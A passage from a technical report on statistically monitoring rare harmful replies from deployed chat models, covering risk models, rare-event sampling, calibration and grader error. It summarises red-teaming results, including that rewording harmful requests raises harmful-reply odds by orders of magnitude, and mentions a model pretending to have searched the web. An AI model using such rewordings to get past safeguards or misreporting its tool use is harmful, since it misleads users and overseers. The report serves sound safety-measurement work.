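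The turn number also depends partly on the model, because a model that refuses more may cause users to reword their requests, which lengthens conversations. A company can check for this by calculating E with and without the turn number. If the two totals start to differ after a release, the model may be changing the conversations. A separate chart of first requests can help settle this, because they have no earlier replies to influence them.

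System prompts require a similar decision. The baseline can use the type of product as a feature, because the user chooses it before the model replies. It should leave out the version of the system prompt if the chart is meant to detect harm caused by a bad edit to that prompt.

#### Using early warnings as outcomes

Predictors that fail as baseline features can still be useful as outcomes to track for early signs of change. In the example, high warnings rose from 100 to 400, and harmful outputs rose from 30 to 90. If both counts follow a Poisson distribution, these increases are 30 and 11 standard deviations, so a chart of warnings would detect the change much sooner than a chart of harmful outputs.

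To build such a chart, the company predicts the probability of a high warning from the request alone, then compares the number of high warnings observed with the number expected. The formulas are the same as for harmful outputs. ForeSight, ProbGuard or a simple count of replies that don't begin with a refusal could serve as the warning. An alarm would still need confirmation from graded replies, because the relationship between warnings and harmful replies can change. ForeSight must be retrained for each model because hidden states are not comparable between models. It is therefore suited to detecting changes within one version. ProbGuard uses output probabilities, a type of output that different models share, and its errors were small on all three models tested.

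Both systems can also be validly used in the baseline if the company replays each new request to the old model, because the hidden states and early tokens then come from the reference deployment and don't respond to changes in the new model. ForeSight would need only the first token of each replay, and ProbGuard about the first ten. For later turns in a conversation, the company would have to leave out the new model's earlier replies or let the old model write its own. This approach appears to be untested.

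### A model specification

A logistic model can combine the admissible features in the same way as EuroSCORE II combines a patient's risk factors. One reasonable version is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + T(k) + L(m) + G(k, m) + D(d) + b·s + c·ln(t) + f·s·ln(t) + g·u.

| Term | Meaning | How to keep it independent of the monitored model |
|---|---|---|
| a | Log-odds for an ordinary first request in English | Fit once on the reference deployment |
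| T(k) | Effect of topic or task k | Classify the user's messages only |
| L(m) | Effect of language m | Detect it from the user's messages |
| G(k, m) | Extra effect of topic k in language m | As for topic and language |
| D(d) | Effect of product d | Use the type of product and ignore the system prompt's version |
| s | Highest prompt risk score so far, on the log-odds scale, minus its usual value | Use one fixed classifier on the user's messages |
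| t | Number of user messages in the conversation | Compare E with and without this term |
| u | Average risk score of the user's requests in earlier conversations | Leave out whether the replies were harmful |

The term f·s·ln(t) is an interaction, which lets one feature change the effect of another. It makes length matter more when the user's messages look dangerous. Since ln(1) = 0, both length terms are zero for a first request.

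In an invented example, a = −11.5, which corresponds to about 1 harmful reply in 100,000. A user asks in Hindi about a medicine, with T = 2.3, L = 0.2 and G = −0.1. The risk score is raised (s = 2), and the coefficients are b = 0.5, c = 0.3 and f = 0.1. The product is the standard one and the user has no history, so D and u are zero. If this is the first request in a conversation, the terms add up to −8.1, which gives a p of about 30 in 100,000. If the same message is the sixth, the length terms add 0.9 and p rises to about 75 in 100,000. With an ordinary risk score (s = 0), being sixth would multiply the odds by 1.7 instead of 2.5.

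#### Pooling sparse combinations

Twenty topics and fifteen languages make 300 combinations. If a reference month had 30 harmful outputs, at least 270 combinations would have none. If the company estimated each combination separately, most would get an expected harm of zero, and others would get a very high value because of one or two harmful replies.

Partial pooling avoids these extremes. It starts from what the topic and the language predict on their own, and moves away from that only as far as the data justify. A simple version multiplies the prediction by

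(O + v) / (E + v),

where O and E are the observed and predicted harmful outputs for that combination in the reference data, and v controls the caution. A value of 4 suits combinations whose true rates typically differ from the prediction by about 50%.

| Predicted from topic and language | Observed | Multiplier without pooling | Multiplier with pooling (v = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
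| 1 | 3 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 300 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

If one harmful reply was predicted and three occurred, the difference could easily be chance, so the estimate moves only part of the way toward the observed rate. It moves almost all the way if 100 were predicted and 300 occurred. A multilevel logistic regression makes much the same adjustment for all combinations at once. It treats the G terms as draws from a normal distribution around zero and estimates from the data how widely they vary. The company can pool the topic and language terms in the same way, which prevents the infinite odds that the 75 English prompts would otherwise produce.

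If the company has few harmful outputs, it should begin with topic, prompt score and product, and add the other terms only if they improve predictions for a later part of the reference period. User history should pass the same test, since no public result supports using it. To collect enough harmful outputs for the fit, the company may grade a larger share of risky-looking replies than of ordinary ones. This makes the fitted intercept a too high, so the company has to correct it before using the predictions as p.

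## Experiments that sample one request thousands of times

A company can measure the risk of a single request directly by repeating it, whereas a surgeon can't repeat an operation on the same patient to measure its risk. A thousand replies are enough to tell a 2% risk from a 4% risk, because a 2% risk would produce about 20 harmful replies, give or take 4, and a 4% risk would produce about 40, give or take 6.

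The number of replies needed for a given precision rises quickly as the risk falls. If the true probability of a harmful reply is p and the model gives n independent replies, the measured share of harmful replies has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). As a fraction of p, that is about 1/√(np), so precision depends on the expected number of harmful replies, np. The standard error is about 50% of p when np is 4 and about 10% when np is 100.

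| True probability p | Replies for a 50% standard error | Replies for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 400 | 9,900 |
| 0.0001 | 40,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.00003 | 133,000 | 3,300,000 |

If none of 10,000 replies is harmful, the 95% upper limit for p is still about 3 in 10,000, ten times the average harm rate of the invented chatbot.

### Harmful replies that a single test misses

Angell and colleagues used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public collection, without the tricks people use to get past safeguards. Five small, openly available models each answered every request 10,000 times with ordinary random sampling. Each model also gave one "greedy" reply to each request, always picking the most probable next token. A grader model scored the replies from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and replies that scored at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

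| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A test with one greedy reply per request would have found 5 requests that Llama-3.1-8B answers harmfully and missed more than 220 others. The number of replies can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but more once each request had over 1,000 replies.

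The 74% is the share of requests that drew at least one harmful reply in 10,000. It is not a harm rate, because a request counts the same whether one of its replies was harmful or half of them were. If each of those requests had drawn just one harmful reply, the average p would be about 7 in 100,000.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of replies needed. The researchers alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful replies more often, sample from the copy, and then correct for the alteration. With k replies x from the altered copy, the estimate is

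p ≈ (1/k) × the sum of h(x) · P(x)/Q(x).

Here h(x) is 1 if the reply x is harmful and 0 if it is safe, P(x) is the probability that the original model would write exactly x, and Q(x) is the probability that the altered copy would. P(x) and Q(x) are easy to compute because a language model assigns a probability to each token, and the product of these is the probability of the whole reply.

Suppose the altered copy writes 500 replies and 100 are harmful. The original model is much less likely to write those 100, so P/Q averages only 0.0005 across them. The ratios then sum to 0.05, and the estimate is 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 replies from the original model would have a 95% chance of including no harmful ones.

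In Angell and colleagues' tests, importance sampling agreed with direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. Importance sampling requires access to the model's internals, which its developer has but outsiders usually don't.

The estimate is correct on average, but a single run can be far off. If the altered copy rarely writes the original model's typical harmful reply, most runs will miss that reply and give too low a value, and an occasional run will include it with an enormous weight. One published estimate for Phi-4 is 5 in a trillion, which nobody could check by direct sampling, so it is safer to read it as "very small".

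Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, retested the method on Llama-3.1-8B and compared it with their own, which samples only from the original model. The model writes many replies in parallel, pausing at intervals so that the unfinished replies can be grouped by how likely they seem to turn harmful. Their method then copies replies in the small groups that seem more likely to turn harmful and drops some from the large groups, adjusting the weights so that each group keeps its total probability. The table shows the error of the average over five runs of 1,024 replies. The last column shows the standard error that direct sampling would have with the same number of replies.

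| Request about | p from 10,000 direct replies | Error, importance sampling | Error, weighted ensemble | Direct sampling (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 31% | 14% | 9% |
| Hate | 3.8% | 44% | 16% | 7% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 129% | 26% | 28% |

Neither method had a clear advantage over direct sampling on these requests, for which harmful replies were not especially rare. The retest may also be unfair to importance sampling. The altered copy gave harmful replies only 0.4% to 2.3% of the time, about as often as the original model, so the alteration had hardly worked. A company that uses importance sampling should first check how often its altered copy gives harmful replies.

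Weighted ensembles do have an advantage when the definition of harm changes. In a test with a tiny story-writing model, Liu and colleagues lowered the score at which a story counted as toxic, which raised the true probability from 4 to 29 in 100,000. Importance samples collected under the old definition gave an estimate of only 12 in 100,000 for the new one, because the altered model had concentrated on the most toxic stories. The best weighted ensembles came within about 2% of the true probability. With importance sampling, a company would have to sample again each time it revised its harm categories.

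In 2026, researchers tried a variant that needs less compute on the small model Qwen 3 4B. They mixed the next-token scores of the original model with those of a less safe version. The logarithm of the harm rate fell roughly in a straight line as the original model's share of the mix grew, so they measured the rate at mixes where harm was common and extended the line to estimate the original model's rate.

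They tested the method on requests that had drawn no harmful reply in 100 attempts. It separated those that would draw one in 100,000 attempts from those that would not, matching direct sampling with up to 30 times as many replies and outperforming importance sampling. However, separating the two groups does not show that the method estimates p accurately. The straight line is an empirical pattern with no theory behind it, and because the scale is logarithmic, a modest error in the slope could make the estimate of p several times too high or too low.

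### What rewording does to the probability

Angell and colleagues also had the AI model Grok-3 reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, in the way that different users might ask the same thing. For many requests the estimated probability moved by several orders of magnitude. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes:

| Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 rewordings |
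|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 1 in a million | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 in 8 million | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 in 5,000 | 45% |

These are the largest of 25 values, so they exaggerate the effect of a typical rewording, and importance sampling may have underestimated the chance of harm for the original wordings. But direct sampling shows the same pattern. With 100 replies per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of 100 requests in their original wording and to 61% in their worst rewording. The figures were 5% and 31% for Phi-4, and 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

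Changing a single word can substantially change a model's behaviour, even when the request's topic, language and length stay the same. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) describes a test with harmless requests that models had wrongly refused. Replacing one word that seemed to trigger the refusal with a harmless synonym lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models, while replacing an unrelated word changed it by at most 2 points. The lower refusal rates did no harm, because the requests were harmless.

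A risk model built on such features gives every wording the same p. Suppose users ask for something in 25 equally common ways, and the model's risk is 19% for one wording and 1 in a million for each of the others. The average is 0.76%, which is far from the risk of any single wording. A company that measured only one wording would probably get 1 in a million and set p 7,600 times too low. It should therefore sample from the full range of wordings that users write. Finer features may not help much. An embedding, for example, which represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers, usually gives near-synonyms similar values.

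### The riskiest request among many

When probabilities vary this much, a large set of requests is likely to include a few that are much riskier than any in a small test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how risky those few would be. They had a model write as many as 100,000 requests for each of 19 pieces of dangerous chemical or biological information, and estimated the probability that each request would draw out the information.

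Let p(n) be the probability that only one request in n exceeds. For large n, Jones and colleagues found approximately that

−ln(−ln p(n)) = a + b · ln n.

The two logarithms look awkward, but the rule is simple: each tenfold increase in the number of requests shrinks the logarithm of p(n) by the same factor. In this invented example the factor is two thirds:

| Number of requests n | log₁₀ of p(n) | p(n) |
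|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1 in 60 |

Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives a reason to expect this. The largest values from many kinds of distribution follow one of three patterns, and the rule corresponds to the Gumbel pattern. Jones and colleagues fitted a and b to the ten riskiest requests in a small test and extended the line.

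Each forecast used a test of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 on the log₁₀ scale). The forecast was within a factor of ten in 72% of cases and too low in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the requests in the test, was too low in 72% of cases.

Most of these tests saved computing by measuring the probability of one fixed sentence, such as a one-line recipe, so they missed every other way of giving the same information. In a more realistic check, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave 100 or 500 replies to each of 10,000 requests, and a reply counted as harmful if it contained a keyword. The average error fell to a factor of 1.5, probably in part because the highest probabilities were large, which left less room for error.

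The same work also forecasts the chance of at least one harmful output when each of n requests gets one reply, which is closer to what a chart needs. When every p is small, this chance equals 1 − e^(−E), so forecasting it means forecasting E. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average. A CUSUM set to detect a doubling of the odds drifts toward false alarms when E is too low by a factor of only 1.44, so these forecasts can't supply the baseline. They are more useful before a release, for judging whether a small test could have missed a request that the model answers harmfully most of the time. They also depend on later requests resembling the tested ones, which stops being true when users find and share a wording that gets harmful outputs.

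Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast from 30% of their reworded requests and predicted the worst case among the other 70% well. However, they split the rewordings at random, so most of the requests in the 70% closely resembled some in the 30% used for the forecast.

### Using sampled probabilities in a risk model

The logistic model for p can be trained on repeated samples without changing its form, because "3 harmful replies out of 1,000" works as well as a single yes or no as a training target. Huang and colleagues used 16 replies per prompt for ProbGuard, which is too few for this purpose, and those replies measure the risk after a reply has begun rather than the risk of the request.

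But thousands of replies to each request are a wasteful way to measure a group's average. Suppose a company can afford N replies in total and gives k of them to each request. If the group's average probability is m and the individual probabilities have variance V, the variance of the estimated average is

[m(1 − m) + (k − 1)V] / N.

The standard error is smallest at k = 1, with one reply to each of N different requests. Suppose 1% of a group's requests have a p of 0.1 and the rest have a p near zero, so that m is 0.001. With 1,000 replies per request, the standard error is ten times as large as with one reply to each of 1,000 times as many requests. The extra replies make the estimate for each request very precise, but the company learns about too few requests. When recorded traffic is plentiful, replaying each request once is therefore the better way to estimate E.

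Repeated sampling is more useful for the top risk band, where requests are scarce. If 5,000 requests a month fall in a band with an average p of 0.004, sampling one reply to each gives about 20 harmful outputs, with a standard error of 22%. Sampling twenty replies to each reduces the standard error to 5% if all the requests are equally risky, and to 6.5% if a tenth of them account for all the risk. Since this band may contribute much of E, a company could run the check before it trusts the chart.

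Two replies per request are enough to show whether the risk model lacks an important feature. If every request in a band had a p of 0.001, both replies would be harmful for one request in a million. In the example where 1% of requests have a p of 0.1, both would be harmful for 100 in a million. So if a company samples two replies to each of 100,000 requests and finds about ten harmful pairs instead of none, the requests in the band have very different values of p, and people can read those ten requests to find what they have in common.

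This also helps explain why requests alone predict harm so poorly. Mishra and colleagues trained guard models to recognise harmful exchanges and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. It was 0.885 when the guard model was given the reply, but only 0.05 to 0.51 when it was given the request alone. Better features might narrow that gap but not close it, because a request with a 19% chance of a harmful reply still gets a safe one about four times out of five.

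Researchers often judge estimates of rare events by their error on a logarithmic scale, which is a poor measure of how useful the estimates are for a monitoring chart. If a request's true risk is 1 in a million, an estimate of 1 in 100 million is off by a factor of 100 but changes E by only about 0.000001. If the true risk is 10%, an estimate of 19% is off by less than a factor of two but changes E by 0.09. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the best estimator depended on how heavily the scoring penalised underestimates relative to overestimates. For a monitoring chart, the main test should be whether the estimates add up to the right E.

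### Which requests, which models

Most of the requests in these experiments were obviously harmful. Angell and colleagues also tested leading but harmless questions, 20 for flattery and 20 for invented facts, and importance sampling worked there too. They chose questions likely to get bad replies because typical safe prompts get them too rarely for the estimates to be checked. Whether the method works for ordinary requests with a risk of a few in 100,000 is therefore unknown. Parulekar and Liu give a reason for caution from a related problem, where the rare event is an unusual input. Importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest events as zero, even with very small models.

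The five models are also small and answered single requests without a reasoning step. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probability of a rare event on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 queries and no access to the models' internals. But the event was an excessively long reply, and the requests were artificial strings of tokens. Eshra and colleagues warn that these probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. For its own risk model, a company would have to sample from the full reference deployment, including the system prompt, filters and usual randomness setting.

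### When the grader's errors outnumber the harm

A grader that rarely makes mistakes can still ruin a measurement of rare harm. If it catches a share s of harmful replies and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones, the measured probability is

p·s + (1 − p)·f.

With s = 1, f = 0.001 and a true p of 0.0001, the result is 0.0011, eleven times the true value. Taking more samples makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this error. Even a grader that wrongly flagged 1 safe reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63% of perfectly safe requests sampled 10,000 times each, close to the 63.9% measured for Qwen2.5-7B.

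Only 17.9% of the requests sent to Olmo-3-7B got any flagged replies. If false flags were spread evenly over requests, the grader wrongly flagged at most about 2 in 100,000 of the model's safe replies. The error rate could be higher if false flags were concentrated in a few requests, or for a model that refuses in a different style.

Human checks of the same grader are less reassuring. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that, of 6,642 replies the grader flagged as harmful, people rated 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, so about 78% of the flags were wrong. (The paper swaps the two percentages, but its description of the ratings fits the counts.) Most of these replies came from attacks, some of which garble the text or try up to 10,000 variations until the grader flags one, so the 78% doesn't carry over to plain requests. Still, repeated sampling gives a grader just as many chances to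 make a mistake.

The measured rate of harmful replies also depends on the grader. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight common graders the same 1,040 replies from two models. One person had labelled 4.2% of the first model's replies and 5.0% of the second's as harmful, while the graders' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. With a grader that scored replies from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above as harmful gave a rate of 4.6%, but counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

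A classifier's total can also look plausible when most of its flags are wrong. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 58 replies and the human labeller flagged 48, but they agreed on only 13. Many of the classifier's false flags were refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. A risk model trained on those labels would learn to predict which requests lead to refusals about weapons, even though its E might look about right.

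When harm is rare, a person can remove false flags by hand. If a request draws ten flagged replies in 10,000, a person can read all ten. Finding the harmful replies that a grader misses is much harder, because they are among the other 9,990. The same check has to apply to the live traffic, or O and E will count different things.

### Right on average, wrong for each request

In the example with 25 wordings, a chart can safely use a p of 0.76% even though that value is wrong for every request in the group. If each new request is an independent draw from the 25 wordings, its chance of leading to a harmful output is exactly 0.76%. The chart uses only one reply to each request, so its false-alarm rate is the same as if every request had that risk. When harm is rare, the CUSUM also depends on the predictions almost entirely through their sum E, so errors for individual requests cancel as long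 as the group's average is right.

The prediction errors stop cancelling when the mix of requests within the group changes. If the wording with a 19% risk spreads from one request in 25 to two in 25, O doubles while E stays the same, and the chart signals a deterioration even though the model hasn't changed. Case-mix adjustment corrects only for changes that the features capture. After an alarm, an analyst can test this explanation by running the recent requests through the old model. If the old model gives as many harmful replies as the new one, the requests have changed.

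The errors also don't cancel when one person repeats a request. A user who sends the 19% wording 50 times gets nine or ten harmful outputs on average, but E rises by only 0.38.

Group averages can also hide a real deterioration. Suppose all of a group's risk comes from one wording that the model answers harmfully 45% of the time, as Qwen2.5-7B did with the request about xenophobia. If a new version doubles the odds of harm for every request, the 45% rises to 62%, and O/E is only 1.38. A CUSUM designed for doubled odds starts to climb at 1.44, so it would usually take a long time to signal. If the same group average came from many requests with small probabilities, O/E would be close to 2. A chart designed for a smaller change, such as R = 1.5, would work in both cases, but at the same false alarm rate it would detect a full doubling more slowly.

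A group average is not enough to decide whether to block a single request. If the company relied on the group's 0.76% average, it would have to block or allow all 25 wordings together. Blocking them would stop 24 that carry almost no risk, and allowing them would let through the one that draws a harmful reply about one time in five.

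## Calibrating probabilities of a few in 100,000

Statisticians designed the usual checks of calibration for common events, and most of them fail when only a few replies in 100,000 are harmful.

### Measures of calibration

Suppose 40 in 100,000 of a deployment's replies are harmful, and a useless risk model gives every request a p of zero. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed frequency, is 0.0004, far below the 0.007 that ProbGuard, the trained predictor of harmful replies, achieved in its best test. A model that predicts twice the true risk for every request also has an error of 0.0004. To two significant figures, the Brier score, the average squared error, is 0.00040 for both models and for a model that gives every request the correct average.

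These measures add up absolute errors, and every absolute error is tiny when harm is rare. The ratio of observed to expected harm (O/E) shows that both models are bad, because it is infinite for the first and 0.5 for the second.

| Measure | Calculation | Value when calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| O/E | Harmful outputs divided by the sum of p, overall and within bands of p | 1 |
| Calibration intercept | Fit a in: log-odds of harm = a + ln(p/(1 − p)) | 0 |
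| Calibration slope | Fit a and b in: log-odds of harm = a + b·ln(p/(1 − p)) | b = 1 |
| Log-likelihood | Add ln p for each harmful output and ln(1 − p) for each safe reply | No fixed value; higher is better |

When harm is rare, the intercept is almost exactly ln(O/E), so it adds little to O/E. The slope adds more, since a value below 1 means the predictions are too spread out, with p too high for risky requests and too low for ordinary ones. If the predictions vary widely, a company can estimate the slope from relatively few harmful outputs. The invented chatbot has 30 harmful outputs a month, but its two groups differ 200-fold in risk, so the slope has a standard error of about 0.07.

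The log-likelihood is useful for comparing two risk models on the same replies. Williams and colleagues used it to score OpenAI's forecasts of harm rates, because its expected value is highest when the forecast equals the true rate. They also reported the factor by which each forecast missed, and the two measures can rank errors differently. For "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and acts as if it had searched the web, the forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, a 21-fold error. For fabricated facts, the forecast was 127 and the actual rate was 322, a 2.5-fold error. But the fabricated-facts error lowers the log-likelihood by about 40% more and also distorts E more, because that forecast missed 195 cases per 100,000, while the calculator-hacking forecast missed 33.5.

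A reliability plot, which shows observed frequency against predicted probability, needs logarithmic axes here because on an ordinary plot 20 centimetres wide, a risk of 200 in 100,000 lies only 0.4 millimetres from the left edge. Each band of predicted probability should contain about the same number of expected harms, because if the bands contained equal numbers of requests, most would have no harmful outputs.

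### How many harmful outputs a check needs

When harm is rare, O has a standard error of about √O, so O/E has a relative error of about 1/√O and a 95% margin of roughly twice that.

| Harmful outputs | 95% margin for O/E | Replies to grade at 4 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±36% | 750,000 |
| 100 | ±20% | 2.5 million |
| 400 | ±10% | 10 million |
| 1,600 | ±5% | 40 million |

Medical statisticians recommend similar numbers of events. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, tested six published models on samples of different sizes and concluded that validation requires at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites a recommendation of at least 100 events and preferably more than 250. Riley, in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part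 3)*, advises calculating the sample size from the precision the particular use requires, rather than relying on such rules of thumb.

One hundred harmful outputs are too few to calibrate the predictions for a CUSUM that is designed to detect doubled odds and has a limit of 4.5. If the true number of harms is 1.1 times the prediction, still well below the 1.44 threshold, false alarms come every 170 expected harms on average instead of every 351. Keeping the error within 10% takes about 400 harmful outputs, and checking five risk bands to within 20% each takes 500.

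Automatic grading at this scale is affordable. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) reports that a strong AI grader costs $0.00156 per short exchange, so grading 2.5 million replies would cost about $3,900 and 10 million about $15,600. Long conversations would cost more. The main difficulties are the grader's errors and the time needed to collect enough replies from one unchanged deployment.

### Fitting on a reduced sample

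Once the replies have grades, the risk model can be fitted without most of the safe ones. This saves effort if some features are expensive to compute or require a person to read the conversation. Suppose the company keeps every harmful output and a random fraction s of the safe replies. Among the kept replies to a given kind of request, the odds of harm are

p / (s(1 − p)),

which is 1/s times the true odds. The fitted log-odds are therefore too high by −ln s, and adding ln s corrects them.

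For example, if 100 of 2.5 million replies are harmful and s = 0.001, the company keeps those 100 and about 2,500 safe replies. A model with no features would fit odds of 100/2,500, or 0.04, which is −3.22 in log-odds. Adding ln 0.001 (−6.91) gives log-odds of −10.13, a probability of 4 in 100,000. Without the correction, the model would predict about 96,000 harmful replies in the full data instead of 100.

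King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, give an equivalent formula and recommend the method for studying wars. Of 303,814 yearly records of pairs of countries, only 1,042 were of pairs at war. King and Zeng estimate that researchers could save up to 99% of the cost by collecting data on all the wars and only a small sample of the peaceful pairs. Once a sample has two to five times as many non-events as events, more non-events add little information.

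Correcting the intercept is enough only if the model has the right form. Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Local case-control sampling*, show this with an invented disease. Eating oatmeal multiplies the odds of disease by 20 for the tenth of people with a family history, but divides them by about 150 for everyone else. A model with a single effect for oatmeal gives an odds ratio of 4.0 when fitted to the whole population. When fitted to equal numbers of sick and healthy people, it gives 0.44, so oatmeal appears protective. The balanced sample gives much more influence to people without a family history, and changing the intercept does not undo that. A risk model for AI harm could make the same error if a language raised the risk for one topic and lowered it for another, and the model left out that interaction.

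Giving each kept safe reply a weight of 1/s removes this bias but makes the estimates less precise. Fithian and Hastie propose a more efficient method that starts from a rough "pilot" model, such as last month's risk model:

1. Keep each harmful output with probability 1 − p and each safe reply with probability p, where p comes from the pilot.
2. Fit a logistic model to the kept replies.
3. Add the pilot's coefficients to the fitted ones.

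This would keep about 30 harmful outputs and 30 safe replies from the chatbot's million monthly replies. If the model has the right form, the variance of its coefficients is only twice what it would be if the model were fitted to all million replies. Multiplying the selection probabilities by c, and weighting the replies for which the result exceeds 1, reduces the factor of two to 1 + 1/c. Harmful outputs are too scarce to lose half of the information, so a company should choose a large c. With c = 100, it would keep about 3,000 safe replies, and the variance would be only 1% higher than with the full million.

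### Choosing which replies to grade

These methods assume that someone already knows which replies are harmful. King and Zeng could look up which cases were wars, but a company has to grade a reply to learn whether it is harmful. To find more harmful replies with the same amount of grading, the company has to select replies using something it knows before grading them.

One option is to grade a larger share of the replies to risky requests than of other replies. Each graded reply then counts as 1/π replies, where π is its probability of being graded. Another option is to run a cheap grader on every reply and have a better grader check the ones it flags. The table compares these options for the chatbot's million monthly replies when the company can afford 100,000 careful grades. It assumes that the cheap grader flags 1,000 replies, including 27 of the 30 harmful ones.

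| | Random sample | All 10,000 risky requests, then 90,000 others | All 1,000 flagged replies, then 99,000 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs found, on average | 3 | 21 | 27 |
| Weight of a harmful output in the remainder | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Standard error of the estimated total | 58% | 38% | 25% |

Grading all the risky requests finds seven times as many harmful outputs as grading a random sample, but it cuts the standard error by only a third. Ten of the 30 harmful outputs come from ordinary requests, and the sample of ordinary requests usually contains one of these or none. Each one found adds 11 to the estimated total. Judging precision by the number of harmful outputs found would therefore overstate it, and the 1/√O rule does not apply to weighted samples. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar method, skewing the sample and then correcting for the skew, to measure failures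 that occur once in 10 million conversations.

Fitting the risk model does not always require the weights. King and Zeng note that ordinary logistic regression stays valid when selection is random within groups defined by the model's features. A company that selects by topic and includes topic in the model needs no correction if the model has the right form. Selecting by a cheap grader's flag always requires weights, because the flag depends on the reply. The flag can guide sampling, but it must not be a feature of the risk model.

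### Few harmful outputs and many coefficients

Logistic regression tends to underestimate the log-odds of rare events in small samples. For a simple model with one feature whose effect is known, King and Zeng approximate the error in the intercept as

(m − 0.5) / (n·m(1 − m)),

where n is the number of cases and m is the average probability. When m is small, this is about −1/(2O). The intercept is therefore too low by 0.005 with 100 harmful outputs and by 0.1 with five. The size of the error depends on the number of events and hardly at all on their rate. Allison (2012), in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, makes the same point with three samples that all have a 2% event rate. Twenty events in 1,000 cases are a problem, 200 in 10,000 may be enough, and 2,000 in 100,000 are plenty.

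The usual remedy is Firth's method, which King and Zeng found gives almost the same results as their own correction. *To tune or not to tune* defines the penalty that the method adds to the log-likelihood as half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix, which measures how much information the data contain about the coefficients. The method also gives finite coefficients where ordinary logistic regression would give infinite ones, as with the 75 English prompts that got no unsafe replies.

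However, Firth's method can seriously distort a monitoring chart by inflating the expected number of harmful outputs. Ordinary logistic regression's predictions add up to exactly the observed number of events in the data used for fitting, even when the log-odds have a small bias. *Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (2021) shows that Firth's method lacks this property and overestimates the average probability. When every p is small, its predictions add up to about O plus half the number of coefficients. With 30 harmful outputs in the reference month and 20 coefficients, E would be about 40, so harm could rise by a third without the chart showing it.

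Adding one constant to all the log-odds from Firth's method removes the excess and keeps the benefits. The analyst fits the constant by ordinary logistic regression, then adds it to each one. *Caveats on Using Firth's Penalization in the Model‐Based Regression Standardization* applies this correction to rare diseases. In the example, the constant is about ln(30/40), or −0.29, and E returns to 30. King and Zeng also raise each small probability, by a fraction equal to about half the variance of its log-odds, to allow for uncertainty in the coefficients. This adjustment also pushes E above O, so it should be left out of the baseline or followed by the same correction.

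Williams and colleagues avoid rates of zero by using Jeffreys smoothing, a simpler relative of Firth's method. They estimate a rate as (K + ½)/(N + 1), where K is the number of harmful outputs among N replies. If none of 100,000 replies is harmful, the estimated rate is about 0.5 per 100,000. This works well for 20 categories with hundreds of thousands of replies each. But if a company applied it to each of 300 combinations of topic and language, it would add half a harmful output to each, or 150 in total. If there were 30 real harmful outputs, E would be about 180. Partial pooling keeps the total close to 30.

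### Errors by the grader

False flags inflate the measured harm rate and hide changes in the true rate. If a grader wrongly flags 0.1% of safe replies, it adds 100 false harms per 100,000. If the true rate then doubled from 4 to 8 per 100,000, the measured rate would rise only from 104 to 108, so O/E would be 1.04 and the chart would barely change.

Missed harms are less of a problem than false flags. If a grader catches only half of the harmful outputs and never flags a safe reply, O and E are both half of their true values, so a doubling of harm still gives a ratio of 2. The chart takes longer to show the increase because it has fewer events. A grader for monitoring should therefore make very few false flags, even if it misses more harm as a result.

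It is better to remove false flags by hand, because subtracting the expected number of them does not work. If a company's grader flags 100 of 100,000 replies known to be safe, chance alone makes the estimated rate of false flags uncertain by about 10 per 100,000, which is more than twice the harm rate the company wants to measure. Reading the roughly 2,600 flags in 2.5 million replies would take one person about two working weeks at two minutes per flag.

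The same grader must score the reference replies and the later replies. If a new version of the grader raised the rate of false flags from 0.1% to 0.15%, flags would rise from 104 to 154 per 100,000. O/E would be 1.48, and the chart would climb towards an alarm even though the AI model had not changed. Williams and colleagues use the same grader before and after a release. When OpenAI's graders for one set of test prompts changed, OpenAI recalculated the old model's results to keep the comparison valid.

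#### Separating grader drift from system drift
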